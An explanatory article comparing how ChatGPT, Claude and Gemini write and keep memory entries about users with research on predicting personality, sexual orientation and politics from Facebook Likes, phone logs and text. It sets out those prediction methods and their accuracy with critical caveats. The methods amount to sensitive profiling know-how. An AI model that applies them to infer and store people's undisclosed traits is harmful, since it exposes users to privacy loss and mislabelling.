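# Sensitive traits, ordinary conversation and what AI assistants record about their users

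## Trait predictions, memory entries and how each is made

Whenever people use an online service, they leave records such as Facebook likes, searches and messages to a chatbot. Researchers call these digital traces, and since 2013 they have shown that models can predict a person's personality, politics or sexual orientation from traces that mention none of these. More recently, AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have begun to keep written notes about their users and use them in later conversations, a function their makers call memory. Some of the notes record what a user wants, fears or believes. Whether writing such a note is the same as predicting a trait depends on how the assistant and the model each work.

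To score a stranger's extraversion from Facebook Likes, a research team first needs a large group of people who have shared their Likes and filled in a personality questionnaire. Software works out which Likes tend to go with higher questionnaire scores, gives each Like a weight, and adds up the weights to give anyone new a numerical score. A single Like carries very little information and may have no obvious connection with being outgoing. The team can also set aside some of the people who filled in the questionnaire and compare their predicted scores with their questionnaire scores to see how far off the predictions tend to be.

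A memory entry is made differently. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT's stored notes, reproduces one recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The language model that was answering the user's questions also wrote that sentence, as a by-product of the conversation. The sentence has no scale or margin of error and is not based on a questionnaire. It may still be true. The entry would read the same whether the user typed nearly those words or asked three anxious questions about changing jobs, from which the model inferred the fear.

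### Traits, passing states and the level between

Extraversion is a trait, a lasting disposition that shows across many situations. Feeling nervous on the morning of an interview is a state, a temporary response to a situation. Personality psychologists place characteristic adaptations between the two. These are the goals, plans and concerns through which a person deals with a particular part of life. For example, someone may have wanted to leave accountancy for two years but keep putting it off for fear of failing. This adaptation lasts longer than a state but is narrower than a trait, and two people who are equally anxious in general could differ on it completely.

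Dash and colleagues treat these as regions of one continuum and argue that ChatGPT's entries lean towards the middle, since desires and intentions outnumber emotions. They attribute this to the product's purpose. An advertiser can use a broad, stable category, but an assistant resuming a project needs to know what the user is trying to do. The explanation is plausible, but labels such as "desire" do not measure how long a state lasts. That label covers both a wish for a cheap dinner and a wish for a different life, although only the second is likely to matter in a year.

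The fear-of-failure entry could fall anywhere on the continuum. It might describe one bad week, a lasting worry about careers, or a general proneness to anxiety that happened to come up in a conversation about work. Because it is undated and in the present tense, it reads like a lasting fact. Another entry in the same audit kept more of the user's hedging, recording that the user "has been feeling lonely at times" despite having friends and family.

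When psychologists measure traits they most often use the Big Five, a set of five broad dimensions:

- openness, or interest in new ideas and experiences
- conscientiousness, or orderliness and self-discipline
- extraversion, or sociability and energy in company
- agreeableness, or warmth and trust towards others
- neuroticism, or proneness to worry and low mood, which some researchers reverse and report as emotional stability

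A questionnaire score on one of these traits shows where a person stands relative to other people. "Fairly high in neuroticism" means higher than most of a comparison group. A memory entry contains no such comparison, so even an entry that is clearly about anxiety can't be converted into a neuroticism score without further work.

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 gives stronger protection to special categories of data, which cover a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnicity, politics, religion or philosophy, and membership of a trade union, as well as genetic data and any biometric data used to identify someone. The list does not include personality or fear of failure, although a diagnosis of an anxiety disorder would count as health data.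 Because of this gap, Dash and colleagues added their own category, psychological memories, for entries that describe a mental state such as a desire, belief, intention or emotion. They argued that legal definitions alone miss much of what makes a stored note revealing.

### Four routes into a profile

A fact can enter a profile because the user stated it, because the system paraphrased something the user said, or because the system inferred it from one remark or from a pattern across many. The examples below of stated, paraphrased and single-remark entries are real ChatGPT memories from the audit by Dash and colleagues. The example of a pattern is an illustration from *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), a study in which ChatGPT users saw what a language model could infer from their chat histories.

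| Route | What the user supplied | What the profile holds |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A remark that the user had already reversed the Senate's power to dissolve the House in a model | The same statement, in the third person |
| Paraphrased | A request for help with questions to put to an employer at the end of an interview | The user is preparing for a job interview |
| Inferred from one remark | "Give me bands like Nirvana" | "User likes Nirvana." |
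| Inferred from a pattern | A sick-leave note to a manager, a fever that had come back, an offer to send a client's work that night | The user may feel pressure to work while ill |

A disclosure is something the user said about themselves, so a paraphrase that adds nothing still records a disclosure. An inference adds something the user didn't say, and how much it adds varies considerably, even within a single message. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rate how well each entry followed from the conversation, on a five-point scale from directly stated to unsupported. When a user asked for cheap meals that would give more energy through the day, ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o rated that entry as logically inferred and the Nirvana entry as weakly supported. The lower rating seems right, since a person can ask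 for bands like Nirvana while choosing a present for a nephew.

The ratings can also make a fact the user disclosed look invented. One user asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. GPT-4o marked the entry as unsupported because it was given only the typed message. Determining how the assistant got a fact therefore requires all the information it had when it wrote the entry.

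Monteiro and colleagues distinguish the routes more sharply by separating memory from inference. They define memory as a piece of earlier input that the system has extracted, word for word or in paraphrase, and can bring back as context, and inference as drawing a conclusion about the user that the input did not state. In their account, the system first extracts explicit facts from the messages, then derives higher-level attributes from those facts. In their example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her role at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a language model can make a plausible guess at all three. The email contains little information about any of them, and the model supplies the rest from what it has learned about workplaces and how people write to their managers, much as the Likes model relies on what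 it learned from the people who filled in questionnaires.

Their software performs the two hops as separate steps, following an earlier design for "general user models". It reads the user's messages and extracts observations, each with a title, a short text, a category and a link to the source message. After removing duplicates and pairing each observation with related earlier ones, it has a language model propose hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence level. In the sick-leave illustration, the hypothesis about pressure to work while ill has a confidence level of 78 per cent, and a reader can trace it back to the messages behind it. Commercial memories are much barer, with entries such as "User likes Nirvana." stated with no confidence level.

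Monteiro and colleagues say that their first hop corresponds to what deployed products call memories. The products do not keep to this definition, since the Nirvana entry, which was in ChatGPT's store, is an inference. It is safer to use "memory entry" for the stored text, whatever its origin, and to check whether each entry records a disclosure or an inference.

Predictions from Likes always rely on a pattern across many Likes, because any single Like is weak evidence. An assistant can make predictions this way only if some part of the system combines many messages. A program that writes one note at a time in response to the current message has limited opportunity to do this, while a program that reviews months of conversation has plenty. The three main assistants differ on this point, and each has changed its method within the past two years.

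### ChatGPT: from a list of notes to a background synthesis

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 in the form now known as saved memories. During a conversation, the model could call an internal tool named "bio", which adds, changes and deletes entries in the user's list. The model's message to the tool was the entry, and the tool returned a fixed confirmation. Dash and colleagues recovered entries from chat histories that volunteers had requested from OpenAI and donated. They searched for the confirmation, then stepped back to the model's message and to the user's message just before it. A saved memory therefore has an identifiable trigger, from which an auditor can start to establish its provenance, the link between an entry and the messages that support it.

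OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of its 2026 system, describes saved memories as dependent on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. But earlier OpenAI documentation, which Dash and colleagues quote, allowed ChatGPT to save useful details "without you needing to ask", and most of the entries in their audit followed no request that they could detect.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a second mechanism, the first version of what it calls dreaming. A background process assembled context from the user's chat history, separately from the saved list, and could pick up things that had merely come up in conversation. The two mechanisms ran side by side for a year because, OpenAI says, dreaming was not good enough to stand alone. On 4 June 2026 OpenAI began to release a system built on dreaming itself, starting with paying users in the United States (Bonifacic,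 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). A roughly fivefold cut in the computing needed to serve free users made it practical to extend the system to them.

The new system synthesises a profile from many conversations and keeps revising it. In OpenAI's trip example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. In a sample answer from the same announcement, ChatGPT uses details from earlier chats to plan the free days around wildlife photography, a need for strong air conditioning at night and a dislike of cramped solo seating. Automatic revision works well for facts with an end date, but a fear of failure has no such date to prompt the system to put it in the past tense.

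OpenAI judges its memory system by whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows preferences and stays current. The tests check later answers, for example whether a vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions. None of them compares a description of the user with an independent measure of the person, as a personality researcher would. This hardly matters for an entry about camera equipment, but it means the tests can't show whether an entry about someone's beliefs or fears is accurate, since a wrong entry can still produce agreeable answers.

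Users see the result as a memory summary, a page of prose that they can correct by typing or by highlighting a passage. In *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help article updated in late October 2026, OpenAI states that the summary is incomplete and may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or derived from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Those sources can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. A list of sources may appear under a personalised answer, but it too may omit some of what shaped the reply.

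The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but leaves the original source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact to delete it from the memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any file or connected app that repeats it. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from the old chats. Users can also switch back to the older list where that option is available.

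The method used by Dash and colleagues works because the bio tool leaves a marker in the conversation when it saves a memory. The newer background process draws on many chats at once, so there is no single triggering message to find. The best evidence on what ChatGPT records therefore concerns saved memories, and it may not apply to the synthesised profile that has largely replaced them.

### Claude: from a daily summary to separate topics

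BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* reported that when Anthropic first gave Claude the ability to search past chats, a spokesperson said it would search only on request and would not build a user profile. Anthropic later added one. In what the company now calls the legacy version of memory, Claude summarised a user's conversations in a single synthesis, which it refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to each new chat outside the user's projects.

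By the end of August 2026 Anthropic had replaced this for most users. Claude now saves memory "as a set of individual topics as you chat", according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can take account of it in the next conversation. Claude chooses what to save, and users can also tell it to remember something. Memory is on by default for individual accounts and off by default for organisations on the new version. Each project, a workspace that groups related chats and files, has a separate memory.

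Users can read, rewrite or delete every topic in the settings. Anthropic says this list shows exactly what Claude remembers, a stronger claim than OpenAI makes about its summary. By default, Claude leaves out subjects such as health, religion and politics. The categories it keeps are mostly practical, including a user's role, communication preferences and "the people and places in your work and life", though a note on how someone likes to work can come close to describing their character.

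Since the redesign, memory entries remain after a user deletes the conversation they came from, until the user deletes them separately. In the legacy version, deleting a conversation also removed its contribution from the synthesis. Once the conversation is gone, neither the user nor an auditor can check whether an entry recorded something the user disclosed or a guess.

### Gemini: chats, instructions and other Google services

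On 13 February 2025, Gemini became able to recall past chats, at first for paying subscribers (Dave Citron of Google, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, 2025). When Google brought the memory feature to British users, it turned it on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

Google stores what users ask Gemini to save separately from what Gemini works out about them. Requests are saved as instructions, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from an older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. The memory feature refers to the user's past chats and uses them "to generate personalised insights", according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and its accompanying answers, which Google updated in October 2026. Google adds that Gemini may use sensitive information from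 those chats. The word "insights" is broad enough to include many inferences. Google is more explicit about its business product, which "infers stylistic preferences and location" from recent conversations, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*.

Until recently, users had no single place to read what Gemini had gathered about them. In November 2026, Google began to release a page called Memory summary, which sorts details under background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, and lets users edit them and look through a history of changes (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). The page is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge found it working on a free account elsewhere. In October, Oberoi and AssembleDebug (2026, *Google is building a home for everything you've asked Gemini to remember*) found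 an unfinished list in the app's code for items that users have explicitly asked Gemini to remember. If Google releases it, users will be able to see their requests on a separate page, rather than in a summary that mixes them with other details.

Deleting a detail from an assistant's memory can leave a record of the deletion. Megan Ellis, a technology journalist, describes an example in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026). She told Gemini in Afrikaans that she had two cats, and the fact appeared in her summary in English. After she asked Gemini to remove it, the assistant could no longer tell her how many cats she had, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats in her summary. This is harmless for cats, but a record that someone had deleted a detail about a pregnancy would reveal most of what they wanted to hide.

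Gemini can also use data from outside the conversation. Users who opt in to a feature called Personal Intelligence can connect Gmail, Google Photos, their search history and their YouTube history. In a help page from March 2026, Google promised "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To delete such a detail, a user has to both delete the chat and disconnect the app, because Gemini may otherwise find it again in whichever one remains. Google's examples are recommendations and travel itineraries, with no mention of personality. But a viewing history is a digital trace of much the same kind as a list of Facebook Likes, rather than something the user tells the assistant.

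## Predicting traits from Likes and other behavioural records

The best-known test of what such traces reveal used Facebook Likes, the clicks with which users publicly endorse a band, a restaurant or a slogan. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, asked how much a list of Likes reveals about matters a person may have chosen to keep private. *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (2021), a review of the field, dates this kind of inference to 2005, and by 2013 researchers had already tried browsing logs, music collections and personal websites. Kosinski and his co-authors applied one simple method to a long list of attributes, from age to sexual orientation, in a sample of more than 58,000 people.

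The 58,466 volunteers lived in the United States and used myPersonality, a Facebook application that collected their profile details, Likes and answers to psychological tests. Their average age was about 26, and 62 per cent were women.

Big Five scores for 54,373 people came from a 20-item questionnaire, and 1,350 people took an intelligence test. Age, religion, politics and relationship status came from Facebook profiles. The team judged ethnic origin from the profile pictures of 7,000 users. Surveys of roughly 800 to 1,200 people covered smoking, drinking, drug use and whether their parents had stayed together.

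For sexual orientation, the team used the profile's "Interested in" field. They labelled a man gay if he listed only men, which 4.3 per cent of the men did, and heterosexual if he listed women. The men labelled gay had therefore already disclosed their orientation on Facebook. A gay man who hid his orientation by listing women counted as heterosexual, so the study can't show how well Likes would expose him.

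### From a table of Likes to a prediction

The researchers arranged the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held 1 if the user had liked the item and 0 otherwise. Users had an average of 170 Likes each, so more than 99 per cent of the cells were zeros.

Regression, the calculation that sets the weights, works badly on such a table. The table has almost as many columns as people, and many columns contain very few 1s, so the weights would mostly fit coincidences. The team therefore first shrank the table with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix algebra method that replaces thousands of columns with a few components. Each component is a weighted sum of Likes, and Likes that tend to occur in the same people's lists get similar weights.

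An invented table with four users shows how this works. The last column gives each user's questionnaire score for openness, from 1 to 5.

| User | Poetry page | Art museum | Football club | Car magazine | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Carl | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Dina | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |

SVD uses only the four columns of Likes. The largest component gives them weights of 0.37, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.37, which are all positive, so it roughly measures how many pages someone likes. The next largest has weights of 0.60, 0.37, −0.37 and −0.60, which contrast poetry and museums with football and cars. A person's arts score is the sum of these weights for the pages they like. Ana's is 0.60 + 0.37 = 0.97, Ben's is 0.60, Carl's is −0.60 and Dina's is −0.97. The two components account for about 95 per cent of the sum of the table's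 squared entries, so dropping the other two loses little information.

The regression then brings in the questionnaire. In this example the number of pages liked is no help, since Ana and Dina like equally many and are furthest apart in openness. The best-fitting equation is

predicted openness = 3.4 + 1.02 × arts score.

Suppose Eva joins, likes only the poetry page and never fills in a questionnaire. Her arts score is 0.60 and her predicted openness is 4.0. Someone who likes the museum and the football club has an arts score of zero and a predicted openness of 3.4, the average.

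Kosinski and colleagues did the same with 100 components, or 30 for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation, for which they had data on fewer people. For attributes with two values they used logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum into a probability. The same Likes can be used to predict every attribute because each regression gives the components its own weights. In the real data, people who liked Hello Kitty tended to score high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, and they were more likely to be Democrats.

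The researchers used tenfold cross-validation to test the regressions on people whose answers had not been used to fit them. They split the users into ten groups, fitted the regression on nine and predicted the tenth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. The method needs little more than standard statistical software, and Kosinski, Wang and colleagues (2016) later wrote a tutorial on it for other psychologists, *Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes*.

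### What the Likes predicted

For attributes with two values, the researchers reported the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Groups compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and Caucasian users | 0.95 |
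| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and heterosexual men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and heterosexual women | 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of cigarettes, alcohol or drugs | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 |

For attributes measured on a scale, the researchers reported the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was highest for age, at 0.75. It was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and about 0.30 for the other three Big Five traits. For satisfaction with life it was only 0.17, and the researchers suggested this was because the questionnaire partly reflects a person's mood that day, whereas Likes build up over a long period. They gave a similar reason for the weak result on relationship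 status, which changes more often than gender or sexual orientation.

Some of the predictive Likes were close to declarations. For example, men who liked the No H8 Campaign, which supports gay rights, were more likely to be gay. But fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked any explicitly gay page, so the model had to infer sexual orientation from Likes for popular items such as Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. Some links had no obvious logic, most famously the one between liking curly fries and high intelligence.

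The researchers gave no such percentage for politics or religion. Liking Barack Obama comes close to stating a party preference, and such Likes may account for part of the 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans.

To see how many Likes a prediction needs, the team took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and ran the model on random subsets of those Likes. Predictions from a single Like were slightly more accurate than guessing, and each further Like improved them by less than the one before. The median user in the whole sample had 68 Likes. Someone who wants to keep their orientation private gains little by not Liking gay pages, because their other Likes carry much of the same information.

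### What the figures mean for one person

In their abstract, Kosinski and colleagues wrote that the model distinguishes gay from heterosexual men "in 88% of cases". The figure is an AUC, which means that when the model is given two men, exactly one of whom is gay, it picks the gay man 88% of the time. A reader would naturally take the phrase to mean instead that the model classifies 88 in 100 men correctly. Later writers repeated the phrase. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a 2016 review, for example, describes the study as predicting sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases".

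AUC is still worth reporting because accuracy can mislead when an attribute is rare. Since 4.3 per cent of the men were labelled gay, a program that called every man heterosexual would be right about 96 per cent of the time without identifying any gay men, but its AUC would be no better than chance. AUC also allows a comparison between rare and common attributes. It doesn't show how far to trust a label attached to one man, because that also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the attribute is among the people being judged.

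Suppose someone runs a model with an AUC of 0.88 on 1,000 people, 50 of whom have the attribute. If the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a single cut-off can classify about 80 per cent of each group correctly.

| | Has the attribute | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model says yes | 40 | 190 |
| Model says no | 10 | 760 |

The model flags 230 people, of whom 190 do not have the attribute, so a person on its list has a 17 per cent chance of having it. Raising the cut-off until the model finds only half of the 50 people who have it would cut the false positives to about 46, but they would still make up about two-thirds of the list.

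For political party, the AUC is 0.85, and the corresponding cut-off is right for about 77 per cent of each group. If a population contains equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, about 77 per cent of the people the model classifies as Democrats are Democrats. The party label is therefore far more reliable than the label for sexual orientation, despite the lower AUC.

A 17 per cent chance is still more than three times the starting chance of 5 per cent, and whoever draws up such a list may not care about the mistakes. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even a wrong prediction could threaten a person's freedom or life. They cited an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins could endanger an unmarried woman whose family would punish her for being pregnant, even if the prediction was wrong.

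Correlations need a similar translation. When predicted and actual scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, the chance that someone predicted to be above the median really is above it is

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

For r = 0.4, about the figure for extraversion, this gives 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. *Toward Psychoinformatics* expresses the same correlation as shared variance, which is 0.4 squared, or 16 per cent. On an extraversion scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate for a person whose prediction is one standard deviation above the average prediction is 54. The range that has a 95 per cent chance of containing that person's score runs from 36 to 72, which includes both clearly introverted and clearly outgoing people.

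The model does better at the extremes. For someone whose prediction is two standard deviations above average (about 2 per cent of people), the chance of actually being above the median rises to 81 per cent. Errors tend to cancel out in large groups, so a company that sends one advertisement to a million predicted extraverts can profit even if the model is wrong about more than a third of them.

The choice of measure can make predictions from the same dataset look much better or worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Active Users' Personality Based on Micro-Blogging Behaviors*, studied 547 users of a Chinese microblogging service. They reported that one set of models distinguished high scorers from low scorers on each Big Five trait with 84 to 92 per cent accuracy, and that another predicted the scores with correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. By the formula above, with a correlation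 of 0.54, only 68 per cent of predicted high scorers would truly be above the median. Sorting people into high and low scorers can be much easier than placing everyone on a scale, especially if a study leaves out the people in the middle. The models also used 845 behavioural features, more than the number of users, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns.

### Phone logs and pooled results

Likes are deliberate, but a phone also records when its owner wakes, whom they call and whether they let the battery run down. For *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues put a logging app on the Android phones of 624 volunteers in Germany and collected 25 million events over 30 days. The app recorded that a call or message took place and how long a text was, but not what was said or written, and it replaced names and numbers with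 irreversible codes.

The team calculated 1,821 measures from these logs, including the average number of outgoing calls a day and how much the time of first use varied at weekends. The volunteers filled in a 300-item personality questionnaire, which scores the five broad traits and 30 narrower facets. The researchers used two layers of cross-validation, an inner one to tune the models and an outer one to test them, so that no model was tested on data used to tune it. They compared each model with a baseline that predicted the average score for everyone.

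Extraversion was the most predictable broad trait, with a correlation of 0.37, and its facet of sociableness reached 0.40. Calls at night and outgoing calls were among the strongest predictors of both. Conscientiousness reached 0.31. Conscientious people started and finished using their phones earlier in the day and checked the weather more. How full the battery was when the owner unplugged the phone helped predict love of order, a facet of conscientiousness. The models did no better than the baseline on agreeableness, at 0.05, or on emotional stability as a whole, though they could predict two facets of emotional stability, carefreeness and self-consciousness. Overall, they beat the baseline on 57 per cent of the traits and facets.

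Stachl and colleagues argued that these figures are probably conservative, because an app that read messages or listened through the microphone would have more data to work with. They also warned against generalising the individual signs beyond their sample. Battery habits in Munich may mean something else in a city with frequent power cuts.

Two meta-analyses pool the results of many studies. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) combined 23 studies of Facebook data and found an average correlation of 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.26 to 0.43. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) combined 21 studies of phones. The table compares the pooled correlations with those from the two individual studies.

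| Trait | Likes (2013) | Facebook data, pooled (2020) | Phone logs (2020) | Phone data, pooled (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.33 | No better than baseline | 0.23 to 0.25 |

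The Facebook figures are close to those from an earlier meta-analysis of social media by Azucar and colleagues. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* lists the meta-analysis's results as ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Extraversion is the easiest trait to predict, probably because much of what Facebook and phones record is contact with other people.

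Both pooled estimates are probably too high. When a study had tried several models, Marengo and Montag used the best-performing one for each trait. They also included a 2013 study of 250 people by Markovikj and colleagues, which reported correlations of 0.59 to 0.71 but did not test its models on people outside the training data. Marengo and colleagues went further in the phone meta-analysis. Where a study reported only the correlations of single features with a trait, they used the largest one and ignored its sign. In a study of 100 people and 50 features unrelated to a trait, the largest correlation will typically be about 0.25 by chance. The extraversion figure looks safe from this problem, since the carefully tested German study found nearly the same value, but the pooled figure for agreeableness looks much less safe.

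Marengo and Montag found that models combining several kinds of trace predicted better than models using one kind, and that adding details such as age and gender also helped. On average, studies that used Likes did no better or worse than those that did not, and the same was true of studies that analysed users' language. They concluded that the predictions were too weak to assess individuals but could be useful for describing groups. For comparison, they noted that two short Big Five questionnaires meant to measure the same trait usually correlate at about 0.75.

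They also expected accuracy to improve as datasets grew, but the pooled results do not yet show this. Hinds and Joinson's *Digital data and personality* (2024), a larger meta-analysis of 42 studies of computer prediction from many sources, found an average of 0.30. An average over old and new studies can hide progress in the newest, but this one gives no reason to think that the typical result has changed much since 2013.

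### Computers against friends and spouses

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 may seem less poor when compared with how well people judge each other. Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell made that comparison in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), using the Likes and questionnaire answers of 86,220 volunteers. They also asked some of the volunteers' friends, relatives, partners and colleagues to judge the volunteers' personalities. They scored each human or computer judgement by how closely it matched the volunteer's own answers.

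Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015) reports that a computer needed 10 Likes to judge someone's personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user at the time had about 227 Likes, so for a typical person the computer was more accurate than a family member but less accurate than a spouse.

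The comparison favoured the computer in some ways. The volunteers described themselves on a 100-item questionnaire, while the human judges filled in a 10-item one, and a shorter questionnaire gives a noisier score. The computer had also learned from thousands of self-descriptions how Likes correlate with answers to this particular questionnaire, whereas the human judges had no such training. Accuracy was measured against the volunteers' self-descriptions, so a husband who correctly judged his wife to be more anxious than she admitted would be counted as wrong.

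Hinds and Joinson's results also cast doubt on the claim that computers judge personality better than people do. They pooled 30 samples, with more than 24,000 people in all, in which people judged the personalities of others. The judgments' correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, all higher than the 0.30 they found for computers. The human and computer studies involved different people and different material, so this is not a direct comparison either. But the 2015 result came from one unusually large collection of Likes, and the wider evidence does not support the claim for computers in general.

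### Volunteers, questionnaires and old Likes

Much of this research draws on the same people. Of the 23 Facebook studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used data from myPersonality, whose users had volunteered for psychological tests and agreed to hand over their profiles. Cross-validation can show that a model works on other people from the same pool, but not that it works on people who would never have joined, and someone with a secret to keep may be less likely to join. The German phone sample was skewed towards young, educated people, with an average age of 24 and 91 per cent holding the school-leaving certificate needed for university.

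The defence of these findings is that different datasets give similar figures. German phone logs and American Likes have little in common, yet the figure for extraversion is between 0.35 and 0.40 in both. Marengo and Montag found that the choice of dataset explained almost none of the variation between results, but this support is weaker than it seems because only a handful of their studies used independent data, and most of those were small. They also noted that few studies included people who did not speak English.

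A harder problem is that researchers in nearly all of this work check their predictions against people's own answers to a questionnaire. People flatter themselves, and they compare themselves with different groups. An actor may think she is shy because she compares herself with other actors, even though she is more outgoing than most accountants. A model trained on such answers learns to predict how people describe themselves, which can differ from how they behave.

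An unreliable questionnaire makes a model look less accurate than it is, because no model can predict random error. Kosinski and colleagues found that when the same people took their openness test twice, the two scores correlated at only 0.50. Predictions from Likes correlated with the test score at 0.43, so they concluded that knowing someone's Likes was roughly as informative as knowing their score. If 0.50 is taken as the test's reliability, the standard correction divides 0.43 by the square root of 0.50, which gives a correlation of about 0.61 with an error-free version of the score. But the low reliability also weakens the comparison, because a test with only 20 items for five traits is an easy standard to match. For the other traits, the predictions reached only about half of the test's reliability.

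Correcting for random error does not remove a bias that people bring to every questionnaire. To deal with that, researchers have to test criterion validity, which is whether a predicted trait is associated with the behaviour and outcomes it should be. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell tested this with outcomes including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's personality scores predicted some of the outcomes better than the volunteers' own scores did.

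That result may not mean that the model had found the real trait, because the computer's score can predict drinking better than a questionnaire does without being a better measure of extraversion. If extraverts drink more and many of them like beer brands, the model will give those Likes a positive weight for extraversion. Its extraversion score will then predict drinking partly because it includes a record of who likes beer, which a questionnaire about parties and conversation does not.

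*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a 2020 study, compares how Facebook users rated their own personality with the personality predicted from their Likes or posts, and treats a close match as a sign of authentic self-expression. The studies described above treat a gap between the two as the model's error. Both readings could be partly right, and the gap alone doesn't show how much of it comes from a person's self-image and how much from a bad prediction.

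Predicting an outcome may not require a personality score. In *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics*, Bjerre-Nielsen, Kassarnig and colleagues (2021) found that less intrusive records tied to the task predicted students' academic performance better than the broad behavioural data that devices collect. This removes much of a university's case for logging students' movements and messages.

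Likes also go out of date. *Desperate Housewives* ended in 2012, and a teenager who joined Facebook last year is unlikely to have liked it. A model that used that page in 2013 would need retraining on current Likes and new questionnaires before anyone could trust it today. Marengo and colleagues note that platforms such as Facebook now often restrict the data researchers can collect.

People's interests seem to last longer than the Facebook pages they like. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, gave a personality questionnaire to 601 Facebook users and examined Likes they had made up to ten years earlier. The researchers grouped pages by topic, so a defunct television series could count alongside a current one. Open people had liked more artistic pages, and conscientious people had liked fewer pages about leisure and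 entertainment. The link with conscientiousness held consistently over the decade. This suggests that a retrained model could still learn to predict traits from Likes. The links are averages over a group of mostly young adults, nearly three-quarters of them women, and they don't show that a ten-year-old list of Likes is enough to describe one person now.

Few systems today would rely on Likes alone. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a review of the field, describes systems that also analyse language, images, speech and social networks. Their uses range from recommending films to detecting mental illness.

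## Judging personality from essays, posts and interviews

Researchers have been predicting personality from language for about two decades. For most of that time they treated text much as Kosinski and colleagues treated Likes, turning each person's writing into a row of numbers and fitting weights to predict questionnaire scores. The numbers often came from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what percentage of a text's words fall into categories such as pronouns, emotion words and words about social life. LIWC ignores word order, so "I was never happy there" adds to the count for positive emotion.

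In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz and colleagues looked for any words and phrases that correlated with a trait, rather than relying on fixed categories. In 2015, Park and colleagues used social-media language to build an automatic personality test. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes the test as about as accurate as people judging from limited cues, or more accurate. But models of this kind, like those built on Likes, still had to learn from people's questionnaire answers.

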